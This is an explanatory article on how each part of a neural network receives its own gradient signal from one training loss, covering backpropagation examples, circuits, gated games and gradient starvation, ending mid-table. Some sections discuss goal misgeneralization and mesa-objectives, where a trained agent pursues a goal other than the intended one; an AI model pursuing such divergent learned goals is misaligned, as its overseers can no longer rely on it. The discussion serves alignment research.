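# How gradient signals reaching individual subcircuits differ from the overall training objective

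## Training by gradient, and three meanings of "objective"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers run it on examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and nudge each weight in the direction that makes them less wrong. The network's error, averaged over the training data, is a single number called the training loss. Each weight is adjusted using a slope, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little, rather than the loss itself. Slopes in different parts of a network can differ greatly in size and in what they depend on. Researchers have asked whether each part is therefore trained on an objective of its own, and whether this affects the goals, if any, that a trained system ends up with.

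### One step of training, by hand

Suppose a network has one input x and three weights. The first weight produces an intermediate value, h = w₁x. The output is ŷ = w₂h + w₃x, so the input affects it both through h and directly. The loss is L = ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the target. If x = 1, y = 3, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 1, then h = 2 and ŷ = 2, which is 1 below the target, so the loss is 0.5.

The slopes come from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss, multiplying the slopes of successive steps. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives a short example: if z = 3x + 1 and L = z², then L changes with z at the rate 2z and z changes with x at the rate 3, so L changes with x at the rate 6z. In the three-weight network, the loss changes with the output at the rate ŷ − y = −1. Since w₂ multiplies h = 2, its slope is −1 × 2 = −2. Since w₃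 multiplies x = 1, its slope is −1 × 1 = −1. The calculation for w₁ goes back one more step. The loss changes with h at the rate −1 × w₂ = −0.5, and h changes with w₁ at the rate x = 1, so the slope for w₁ is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

The list of slopes (−0.5, −2, −1) is the gradient. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 2.05, 0.7 and 1.1, the output rises to 2.535, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.11. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

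Real networks work the same way but have more values to track. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the procedure into a forward pass, which computes and stores the intermediate values, and a backward pass, which computes the slopes layer by layer. Each layer receives its error signal, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output (−0.5 at h in the example). The layer uses this signal to compute the slopes for its own weights and passes back the slope with respect to its input. The procedure takes little computation because each step back reuses terms from the step before, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) points out. According to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), "backpropagation" strictly names only the computation of the slopes, not their use. This distinction matters because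 an experimenter can change the slopes on their way back without changing the update rule.

In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights at each step using one random example or a small random batch, rather than the average over all the data. Each step therefore follows a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

Squared error suits the toy example, but classifiers and language models mostly train on cross-entropy loss. The network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The loss never quite reaches zero. As Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023)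 point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, this means a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits, which usually takes larger weights.

Weight decay pulls the other way, drawing each weight towards zero. It adds to the loss a small constant α times half the sum of the squared weights, which contributes αw to the slope at a weight of size w. Training settles only where this contribution balances the slope from the rest of the loss. Weight decay is also the only part of a weight's signal that doesn't depend on the rest of the network. Everything else arrives through other weights, as the slope at w₁ arrived through w₂.

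### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a list of numbers that starts as a code for the token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A final set of weights turns it into logits for the next token.

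Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another and adds its result to the stream. A feed-forward layer (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Since every layer adds its output to the stream, a component can directly affect any later component. But the stream has limited room. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

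### Circuits, and why they share weights

A component is any part of a network singled out for study, such as a layer, a head, a branch or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. This use of the term goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of some features and the weighted connections between them. The paper traced how an image classifier builds curve detectors out of simpler line and curve detectors. A subcircuit is a circuit inside a larger one.

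The standard example of a circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at school, and Robert gave a ring to", where the next word should be "Matthew". In GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, some heads detect that "Robert" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal about the repeated name into the residual stream, which steers the mover heads away from that name so that they copy the other one. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared this circuit with the one the same model uses to answer a question about the colour of one of three listed objects. Of the 32 heads that mattered most, 25 were common to both. Mostly the same heads did the copying, and the main difference was in which heads determined where the copying heads attended.

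This may not mean that two similar tasks share one algorithm, because even unrelated tasks can share most of their components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five language models, then knocked out circuits by setting their activations to zero. With circuits built from whole heads and feed-forward layers, knocking out a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit did (5.4 points with a second extraction method). In one model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers.

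Circuits built from single neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they were barely consistent across examples of the same task. A circuit's boundaries also depend on the extraction method, which makes it hard to speak of "the" circuit for a task. For the same task, the two methods agreed on only 23% of the components that either of them picked, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

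Li and Subramani suggest two reasons why components are shared so much. Feed-forward layers may do general work that every task needs, such as storing facts, and networks may represent more features than they have dimensions, so that unrelated features have to share a component. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Sharing can occur even when nothing in the task favors it. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on data with several independent hidden factors. The models kept the factors in separate subspaces of the residual stream, but the attention heads did not have to divide their work by factor, because the task fixed only the heads' total contribution.

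A circuit therefore has no gradient of its own during training. A shared weight gets a single gradient value, summed over everything it does on the examples in the batch. One update can also strengthen several circuits at once. *Easing Optimization Paths* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a network receives two copies of the same input side by side. A gradient step reinforces the paths from both copies to the answer, though one path would be enough.

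### Three things called "objective"

The word "objective" has at least three uses in this area, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The first meaning is the training loss, a single function for the whole network. A component's effective objective is the loss as a function of that component's weights alone, with the rest of the network held at its current state. In the worked example, with w₁ and w₂ frozen at their starting values, the loss is lowest at w₃ = 2. After one training step, the product of w₁ and w₂ has grown and the best value for w₃ has dropped to 1.565, although the loss function and the data are the same. Minimizing each effective objective separately can also increase the training loss. If all three weights had moved at once from their starting values to their individual best values (4, 1 and 2), the output would have been 6 and the loss 4.5, nine times its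 starting value.

A learned goal is an outcome that a trained network represents and steers towards, including in situations unlike those in training. Every component that training can change has an effective objective, but many networks may have no learned goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which all three objectives differ. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions, and training maximizes expected reward instead of minimizing loss. The program in this experiment played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network had shared image-processing layers that fed two output heads, an actor that chose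 the moves and a critic that predicted how much reward was still to come.

The objective of training was to get the coin. The critic head's effective objective was accurate prediction, so a critic that correctly predicted the player's death did as well as one that correctly predicted a coin. The trained program pursued neither objective. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the player mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible there. When the researchers then made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the player went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The player's goal seems best described as "move right".

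The example has two weaknesses. First, actor-critic methods give the two heads separate loss terms, so it is not very surprising that the heads learned different things. A network with a single, undivided loss is the harder case. Second, "move right" was inferred from behaviour, and nobody located it inside the network.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of a related program, a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three simple distances predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked where the cheese was.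 Raising a single activation in one of them, out of 32,768 at that layer, often sent the network to the matching spot in the maze. The control was only partial, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other cheese-tracking circuits that the researchers did not find. Still, the network represented a location and steered towards it, and it had more than one such target, depending on the maze.

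Most later writers use the vocabulary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The "base objective" is the training loss or expected reward. The "mesa-objective" is the internal criterion a trained network uses to rank options as it searches through them. This is narrower than a learned goal, since a network that does no such search has no mesa-objective. The "behavioural objective" is whatever the system's behaviour appears to pursue. Even an object that does no search, such as a bottle cap, has one. A component's effective objective is none of these three. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that "mesa-optimizer", their term for a network that runs such a search, does not mean a subagent inside the network. Similarly, a head or circuit's effective objective describes how training changes it, and having one does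 not make it a small agent with aims.

All parts of a network train on the same loss, and a small enough step by any weight down its own slope lowers that loss, so the parts are not simply trained against each other. If their training signals differ in a way that matters, the difference has to come from the state of the rest of the network and from the examples on which each part is active.

This question arose in several lines of research. Researchers studying shortcut features asked why networks learn cues that predict the answer only in the training data, and those studying circuits asked how a network that could solve a task in several ways settles on one. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) drew on ecology, treating the candidate solutions as species competing for limited resources. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued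 that reward reinforces particular computations inside the trained agent rather than becoming its goal. This idea is close to shard theory, which *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* interprets as a claim about loosely coupled circuits that compete within one network.

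## How one loss becomes a different signal at each component

In the three-weight example, a single error of −1 at the output gave slopes of −0.5, −2 and −1. Much of the disagreement over whether components have "objectives of their own" comes from different interpretations of the rule that produces these differences.

### The update for one component

Take a component with weights w, and let hᵢ be its output on training example i. The loss on that example depends on w only through hᵢ, so the chain rule gives

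slope of the training loss in w = average over examples of (slope of hᵢ in w) × δᵢ

where δᵢ is the error signal, the slope of the loss on example i with respect to hᵢ. If the component outputs a list of numbers, each entry has its own product and the products add up.

Where w multiplies an input, the derivative of h with respect to w is that input, which gives the pattern that *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) writes as "gradient = error × input". A neuron's error signal is a weighted sum of the error signals in the next layer, multiplied by the neuron's sensitivity to its input. The weights in the sum are those of the connections from the neuron to that layer.

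The slope of h depends on the data and on the weights before the component, while the error signal depends on the targets and on the weights after it. *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel* (2015) concludes that, at a point where the gradient is zero, a weight deep in the network must in most cases depend on the inputs, the targets and all the other weights. A learning rule that uses only what is available at the unit therefore usually can't reach such a point.

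### A local objective with frozen error signals

If we fix every error signal at its present value, we can define a local objective J(w) as the average of δᵢ × hᵢ(w). At the current weights, J has the slope given above, so one gradient step on J is one step of ordinary training. The rest of the network affects J only through the fixed error signals. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016) uses this by giving a module a small model that predicts the error signal from the module's output, so the module can update without waiting for the backward pass.

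Squared errors make this easier to picture. In *Conducting Credit Assignment by Aligning Local Distributed Representations* (2018), Ororbia, Mali and colleagues give each layer a target, equal to its current output minus its error signal, and a loss of half the squared distance to that target. They prove that one simultaneous gradient step on all these losses equals one step of backpropagation, provided the targets stay fixed during the step. In the worked example, h = 2 and its error signal is −0.5, so the target is 2.5. The slope of ½(w₁ − 2.5)² at w₁ = 2 is −0.5, as before.

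The equality holds for only one step. Further steps on this local loss would converge to w₁ = 2.5, but with the other weights frozen, the training loss is lowest at w₁ = 4. The linear version, J = −0.5w₁, has no minimum. *LocoProp* (Amid, Anil and Warmuth, 2021) deliberately takes several steps on each layer's frozen loss. The resulting update differs from backpropagation's and resembles those of methods that need more computation because they use the curvature of the loss. On a standard optimization benchmark, taking several steps converged considerably faster than taking one.

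Many local functions therefore share the same slope at the current weights and disagree everywhere else, and a single training step cannot distinguish them. The effective objective is the one that keeps the error signal up to date as w moves. For networks without nonlinearities, Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, writes it out for each unit. Multiply the weights along every path from the unit to the network's output, and let s be the sum of these products. Let r be the part of the output that bypasses the unit. Under squared error, the unit's loss is

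s² × (unit's output − (y − r)/s)²

Each unit thus performs a linear regression on a residue, (y − r)/s, what the rest of the network has left unexplained, converted to the unit's own scale. The factor s² reflects how sensitive the output is to the unit. For w₁ in the example, s = 0.5 and r = 1, so the residue is (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4, which matches the best value found earlier.

### How the signal departs from the loss

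The training loss gives every example the same weight, but the gradient does not. With cross-entropy, as Amid and colleagues note, the error signal at the logits is the predicted probability minus the label. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the error signal at that answer's logit is −0.01. At a probability of 0.5, it is −0.5, fifty times as large. Each component therefore receives an average over the data reweighted by residual error, the part of the prediction error that the whole network has not yet removed.

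The signal is also multiplied by the current downstream weights. If w₂ were zero, w₁ would get no signal however wrong the output was, and if w₂ were negative, the signal would change sign. Two networks can therefore agree on every output and on the loss while their components receive quite different signals. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect in a network whose output is the product of two weights, a × w, with a target of 2. Each weight grows at a rate equal to the residual times the other weight. At (a, w) = (1, 1) and at (2, ½), the output is 1 and the loss is 0.5. From (1, 1), each weight grows at rate 1 and the output rises at rate 2. From (2, ½), a grows at rate 0.5 and w at rate 2, so the output rises at rate 4.25.

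As the example with targets of 2.5 and 4 showed, the signal is reliable only near the current weights. It also changes as the other parts learn. Wang and colleagues trained a network of 240 hidden units on three data points and compared it with a common approximation that keeps the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights fixed at its initial value. The approximation's error grew during training because the real sensitivities had changed.

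### Two components that share a logit

Suppose a classifier's logit is u + v, where u and v are the outputs of two components that each detect a different feature. If the label is positive and the loss is logistic (cross-entropy with two classes), the loss is log(1 + e^−(u+v)). Its derivative with respect to v is −1/(1 + e^(u+v)). We call the size of this derivative the signal to v, and it equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong class.

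With v = 0, the signal to v is 0.5 when u = 0 and 0.018 when u = 4. The second feature is equally informative in both cases, but when u = 4 the first component has already removed most of the error, so the signal is 28 times weaker.

Now suppose a tenth of the examples lack the first feature, so u = 0 on them regardless of what the first component has learned.

| u where the feature is present | v | Signal to v, feature present | Signal to v, feature absent | Average signal | Share from the tenth |
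|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.066 | 76% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.119 | 0.014 | 84% |

Once u has reached 4, three quarters of the signal to v comes from a tenth of the data. As v grows, its signal shrinks further and becomes more concentrated. The growth of v also weakens the signal to u, from 0.018 to 0.0025 on the examples that have the first feature. On the other examples, the first component gets no signal, because its output there doesn't change with its weights.

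So far only the size of the signal has changed, and every example still pushes v up, but a small change to the set-up can reverse the direction too. Let v = w × c, where the cue c is −1 on the nine tenths of examples that have the first feature and +1 on the tenth that lack it, and let w start at zero. Before the first component has learned anything, the average push on w is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.4, so w falls and v comes to support the right answer on the majority. If u is already 4, the push is 0.05 − 0.016 = +0.034, so w rises and v comes to support the right answer on the minority. The data and the loss function are the same in both cases, so what the second component learns first depends on whether the first component has already learned its feature.

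### Why the loss still falls

When all the weights follow plain gradient descent in very small steps, no component's update raises the training loss. Each component's signal is a partial derivative of that same loss, so the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared slopes. Grouped by component, this is the sum of the squared lengths of the component gradients, and none of its terms is negative. In the three-weight example, the rate is 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25. With a learning rate of 0.01, this predicts a drop of 0.0525, and the actual drop is 0.0512. In the example with the cue c, the fall and the rise in w both lower the training loss at the moment they happen.

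Game theory can precisely describe components that receive different signals. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière et al., 2018) defines a game as a set of players, each of which can be just a block of weights with its own loss. All the players descend their own losses at the same time, and in general no single function decreases as a result. For example, if x descends xy while y descends −xy, the pair circles the origin forever.

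They test for a single underlying function by checking for symmetry, meaning that the change in x's slope when y moves a little equals the change in y's slope when x moves a little. The circling game fails because the two changes are +1 and −1. Games that pass are called potential games. A game in which all players have the same loss always passes, because the two changes are the same second derivative. The logit example shows that two components can weaken each other's signals while sharing one payoff. Because the payoff is shared, raising u weakens the signal to v at exactly the same rate as raising v weakens the signal to u (0.25 per unit when both are zero).

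A shared payoff doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Deep Learning Games*, Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016) assign a player to the incoming weights of each unit and give all these players the same utility. Additional players supply straight-line approximations of the loss and activation functions. They prove that the game's Nash equilibria, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice, correspond one to one with the critical points of the training problem. For unconstrained weights, these are the points where the gradient is zero. Some critical points are bad solutions. In the two-weight network with output a × w, for example, a = w = 0 gives an output of 0 and a loss of 2. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0, but setting both to √2 would bring the loss to zero.

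The theorem assumes smooth units. It also requires that a single player control all connections that the architecture forces to have equal weights, because separate players choosing independently could pick different values.

### Gated games

Most image classifiers of the past decade use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In Balduzzi's theory of ReLUs, each unit works as a gate. When it is off for an example, it adds nothing to the output and backpropagation returns no error to it, so its weights don't change. When it is on, it behaves like a linear unit. Each example therefore activates a linear subnetwork, and only the units in it learn from that example.

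In a gated game, the units are the players. An active unit's loss is the loss of the whole network, and an inactive unit has no loss in that round. If the other units and the gates are held fixed, the network's output is a linear function of an active unit's weights. A loss that is convex in the output (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) is therefore also convex in those weights, even though it isn't convex in all the network's weights together.

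The theory measures learning by regret, which is a player's average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight, given what the other players did. Gated regret counts only the rounds in which the player was active. Balduzzi shows that if every unit's gated regret shrinks towards zero, the record of the weights over training approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no unit could have lowered its average loss over its active rounds by keeping one fixed set of weights. For gradient descent, the bound on a unit's gated regret shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds in which it was active. The constants in the bound depend on the size of the unit's inputs and error signals, which in turn depend on the other units.

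The main theorem also concludes that the network converges to a critical point at a rate set by the gated regrets. It assumes that the weights are confined to bounded sets and that the loss is convex in the output. It doesn't guarantee a local minimum, and the convexity argument fails for sigmoid and leaky ReLU units. The step from equilibrium to critical point seems the least reliable part, since its proof is only a few sentences long.

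The definition of gated regret matters more than the convergence rate for the question of separate objectives. Each unit optimizes the common loss, but only over the inputs that activate it. A unit that is active only for pictures of animals gets no correction from pictures of cars. Balduzzi also points out that a permanently inactive unit has zero gated regret, so by this measure it has learned perfectly.

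### What breaks the identity

The sum-of-squares result holds for plain gradient descent with tiny steps on one differentiable function. Practical training departs from these conditions in several ways, and some weaken the result more than others.

If the gradients of auxiliary losses flow to every component, training still minimizes one function, the sum of all the terms, though the main term may rise for a while. When each component receives gradients only from its own term, training minimizes many local objectives instead. *Deep supervised learning using local errors* (2017) trains every layer on the errors of a classifier attached to that layer. The paper acknowledges that this gives up a core principle of backpropagation, the joint adjustment of all weights towards one goal.

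A stop-gradient lets a value pass forward but blocks the gradient from passing back, and the resulting updates can fail to be the gradient of any single function. Suppose the loss is ½(a − b)² + ½(b − 3)², with a stop-gradient on b in the first term. The slope for a is a − b, which depends on b, but the slope for b is b − 3, which doesn't depend on a. If both slopes came from one function, the derivative of the first with respect to b would equal the derivative of the second with respect to a, but here they are −1 and 0. Balduzzi and colleagues list several designs that optimize no single objective, including synthetic gradients, hierarchical reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to detect fakes.

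With hard gates, the gradient leaves out the effect of opening or closing the gate. The function (max(0, x) − 1)² equals 1 at x = −0.1 and 0 at x = 1, but its slope at −0.1 is zero, so gradient descent starting there does not change x. Similarly, when a router sends each token to a few expert subnetworks, the other experts receive no gradient from that token.

With weight decay, the loss plus the penalty still falls in small steps, but the training loss by itself may not.

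Most large models train with optimizers such as Adam, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a training example moves a weight a lot only if its gradient is large relative to that weight's recent gradients. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in loss on any text after a step of AdamW, a common variant, into a contribution from each training example in the batch, one from momentum (the carried-over average of earlier gradients) and one from weight decay.

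Adam can therefore largely undo the weakening of the signal to v in the logit example. If the slopes behind v all shrink 28-fold and stay there, the running estimate shrinks too, and the steps return to about their old size. But Adam divides every example's contribution to a given weight by the same number, which leaves the mix of examples unchanged. Three quarters of the push still comes from a tenth of the data, and a shift in direction like the one with the cue c remains. Without momentum or noise, rescaling also keeps every term in the sum of squares non-negative and changes only the terms' relative weight.

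When training steps are large and noisy, many weights can move in directions that raise the loss. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divided the change in training loss at every step among the individual weights of small image classifiers. Multiplying each weight's gradient by its movement overstated the total fall in loss by 75% in the best case and by more than 4,000% in the worst, so the paper used a finer integration along the path. In an average step, only 50 to 58% of the weights that had any effect moved in a direction that lowered the loss, while the rest raised it.

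Whole layers can also raise the loss. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the first and last layers did so on balance over the whole of training, consistently across ten runs. Lan and colleagues suspected a time lag, because with the usual momentum setting an update uses information that is nine steps old on average. When they reduced the momentum of the last layer alone, it went from raising the loss to lowering it, almost in proportion to the reduction in lag, but neighbouring layers got worse. The pattern isn't universal, since every layer helped in two networks trained on handwritten digits. It shows, though, that a layer can follow its gradient and still raise the loss overall, because the loss surface has changed by the time the layer moves.

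Finite steps can even give two parts of a network literally different objectives. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a single loss L, gradient descent with learning rate h most closely tracks smooth descent on L + (h/4)‖∇L‖², where ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the gradient. Ordinary training therefore also favors flat regions. If two halves of a network are updated simultaneously at the same rate, however, both follow this same modified loss.

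If the two halves of a network are updated in turn, they descend different modified losses. With equal learning rates, the half updated first descends the original loss plus a penalty on the size of both halves' gradients. For the half updated second, the term for the first half's gradient is negative, so minimizing its modified loss encourages a larger gradient there. In a test on handwritten digits, alternating updates gave larger gradients and less stable training. The effect is minor in standard training, because the extra terms are proportional to the learning rate and the two modified losses differ only because of the alternation. For halves trained as players whose losses differ in more general ways, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) finds that this kind of smooth approximation to the updates can't be used to construct modified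 losses. It instead builds a different smooth approximation for each training step, with correction terms that can be written as gradients.

### How the answer depends on the cut

Whether two components get different signals depends partly on how we divide the network into components. The simplest way is to sort the weights into separate blocks, such as layers or heads, so that each weight belongs to one component and the components' contributions to the fall in loss sum to the total. But these blocks may not match the computations the network performs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a language model's weights into subcomponents with recognizable roles, and in the attention layers these typically span several heads.

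One can also measure slopes along directions in weight space that mix many weights, and *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) uses such directions to divide up changes in loss. For plain gradient descent, any set of perpendicular directions is as valid as the original weights. The squared slopes still add up to the same total, but how that total is divided depends on which directions one chooses. In the three-weight example, if the first axis points along the gradient, it has the entire slope and the other two axes have none.

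The signals also differ when the components are paths instead of individual weights. The output of the three-weight network is (w₁w₂ + w₃)x, which has two paths with strengths w₁w₂ and w₃, both equal to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to each strength is −1, so the two paths receive the same signal, whereas the individual weights received −0.5, −2 and −1. The paths still learn at different speeds. The strength w₁w₂ grows at rate w₁² + w₂² = 4.25 and w₃ at rate 1, which add up to the 5.25 found above.

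The two contributions simply add up only because the paths share no weights. Suppose a weight a lies on two paths with strengths ab and ac, and that all three weights equal 1. Let the loss fall by 1 for each unit increase in ab and rise by 3 for each unit increase in ac. Then b grows at rate 1, but a shrinks at rate 2 because its slope sums over both paths. The strength ab therefore falls at rate 1, although raising it would lower the loss. The total loss still falls because ac weakens. The guarantee that no component moves against its own slope applies only to separate blocks of weights, so it doesn't cover circuits that share weights, as most of those found in language models do.

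## Solvable models of features and pathways that compete

When two components add to one logit, as u and v did above, the growth of one weakens the signal to the other. That calculation set u to chosen values. To find out how much the second component grows over a whole training run, researchers have built models simple enough to solve, with an equation for each feature or pathway.

### A common feature and a rare one

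Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs that sorts inputs into two classes. Every example of the first class contains a common feature, and a fraction f also contain a rare feature. Neither feature occurs in the second class, so either is enough to identify the first.

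Let a be the logit that the network gives to the common feature alone, b the logit for the rare feature alone, and q(m) = 1/(1 + eᵐ) the probability of the wrong class at logit m, which is also the size of the error signal. If we hold the output weight at 1 (in the paper it grows too), the equations are

rate of a = (1 − f) × q(a) + f × q(a + b)

rate of b = f × q(a + b)

The rare feature gets a signal only from examples that contain it, and on those examples the common feature has already removed part of the error. Since q(a) is never smaller than q(a + b), the common feature's logit a grows at least 1/f times as fast as the rare feature's logit b. If training stops when a reaches m, b is therefore at most f × m.

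Suppose f = 0.1 and training stops once the network's confidence reaches 99.99% on every example of the class, which takes a logit of 9.2. Its confidence on an input with only the rare feature is then at most 72%. For f = 0.01, the limit is 52%, barely above chance.

This bound accounts only for the feature's rarity, since b would equal f × a even if the errors never shrank. Solving the two equations numerically, with a and b starting at zero, gives b = 0.67, or 66% confidence, when a reaches 9.2. Without the common feature, the same tenth of the examples would have taken b to about 7, or 99.9% confidence, in the same training time. So the rare feature is learnable, but the common feature slows its learning.

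The model makes the strong assumptions that inputs from the same class resemble each other more than inputs from different classes do, and that each hidden neuron responds to only one class from the start. To test the idea on a real network, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog photograph in a set of cats and dogs and darkened every cat. The trained network classified all the modified test images correctly, but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones. They concluded that brightness had starved all the other features. The result shows that brightness decided the answers, but not that the network had learned nothing about whiskers or ears, because a weak feature that brightness overrides would give the same score.

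### Starvation in a linearised network

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) replaces frequency with a more general notion of strength. Its theory covers very wide networks, in which each weight moves so little that the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights hardly changes. The outputs can then be approximated as a linear function of the weights. Wang and colleagues found this approximation inadequate for their 240-unit network.

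The paper defines features as perpendicular directions in weight space. They come from the singular value decomposition of a matrix with one row per training example and one column per weight. Each entry is the slope of that example's output with respect to that weight, multiplied by the example's label (+1 or −1). Each feature j has a strength sⱼ and a list of numbers uᵢⱼ, which give the amount of the feature in each example i. The features need not match anything a person would name, such as colour or shape.

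The network's response to feature j, zⱼ, is the sum over examples of uᵢⱼ times the margin, which is the example's label times the network's output. Feature i starves feature j if increasing sᵢ² lowers zⱼ at the end of training.

Training minimizes the logistic loss summed over the examples, plus weight decay with constant α. Let qᵢ again be the probability of the wrong class on example i. At the minimum, weight decay exactly balances the errors, which gives two sets of equations:

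zⱼ = (sⱼ² / α) × sum over examples of uᵢⱼ qᵢ

qᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(margin of i)), where the margin of i = sum over features of uᵢⱼ zⱼ

Each response depends on all the errors, each of which depends on all the responses. Two features can affect each other only through examples that contain both.

These equations have no general solution, so the paper's main theorem covers the smallest case, with two features and two classes. Example 1 consists almost entirely of feature 1 and example 2 almost entirely of feature 2, but a small coupling δ mixes them. Example 1 contains √(1 − δ²) of feature 1 and −δ of feature 2, while example 2 contains δ of feature 1 and √(1 − δ²) of feature 2. The theorem is that, if feature 1 is the stronger feature, strengthening it further reduces the final response to feature 2.

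For example, when δ = 0.28, α = 1 and s₁² = s₂² = 4, the error on each example is 0.26 and the response to feature 2 is 0.71. Raising s₁² to 36 lowers the error to 0.05 on example 1 and to 0.18 on example 2, which feature 1 now helps to fit. This leaves less error to drive feature 2, so the response to it drops to 0.63.

The sign of the coupling δ matters more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary attributes starvation to unequal strengths and coupled features, but the formula at the end of the proof has a factor of −δ, and the supporting lemma assumes that δ is positive. With δ = −0.28, feature 1 points to the wrong answer on example 2. Raising s₁² from 4 to 36 increases the error on that example from 0.26 to 0.30 and the response to feature 2 from 1.29 to 1.32. A strong feature therefore starves a weak one where they agree but increases the response to it where they disagree, much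 as the first component in the earlier example could reverse the push on the cue c.

The proof also assumes weak weight decay and small errors, and it keeps only terms proportional to δ. The paper says the same reasoning extends to more features, taken in pairs, but does not prove this.

### Spectral decoupling

The equations suggest a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the outputs. Weight decay penalizes the use of strong features only lightly, because a small change in the weights along a strong direction has a large effect on the outputs. Spectral decoupling instead adds c/2 times the sum of the squared logits to the loss, which penalizes the weights along each direction in proportion to that direction's squared strength.

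The derivation takes one line if the network has enough weights to set the output on each training example independently. The loss is then a sum of separate terms, log(1 + e^(−m)) + (c/2)m², one for each example's margin m. Setting the slope to zero gives

q(m) = c × m

The final margin no longer depends on the strengths or the coupling, and it is the same for every example. In the numerical example, c = 0.25 gives a margin of 1.04 on both examples and a response to feature 2 of 0.71, however strong feature 1 becomes.

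The paper gives an intuitive reason for this. Midway through training, a network can reduce its loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident also raises the logits on all the other examples with the familiar feature, which increases the penalty.

The margins are decoupled only at the endpoint, though. Under ordinary gradient descent on the penalized loss, they still move together before reaching it, and strong features are still learned first.

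The paper's simplest test uses two interlocking crescents of points, which a network with 500 hidden units has to separate. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to leave a gap of 0.1, a straight line was enough, and the network learned a boundary that ignored the vertical coordinate. Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary, but longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and the Adam optimizer did not.

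The other tests used images:

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
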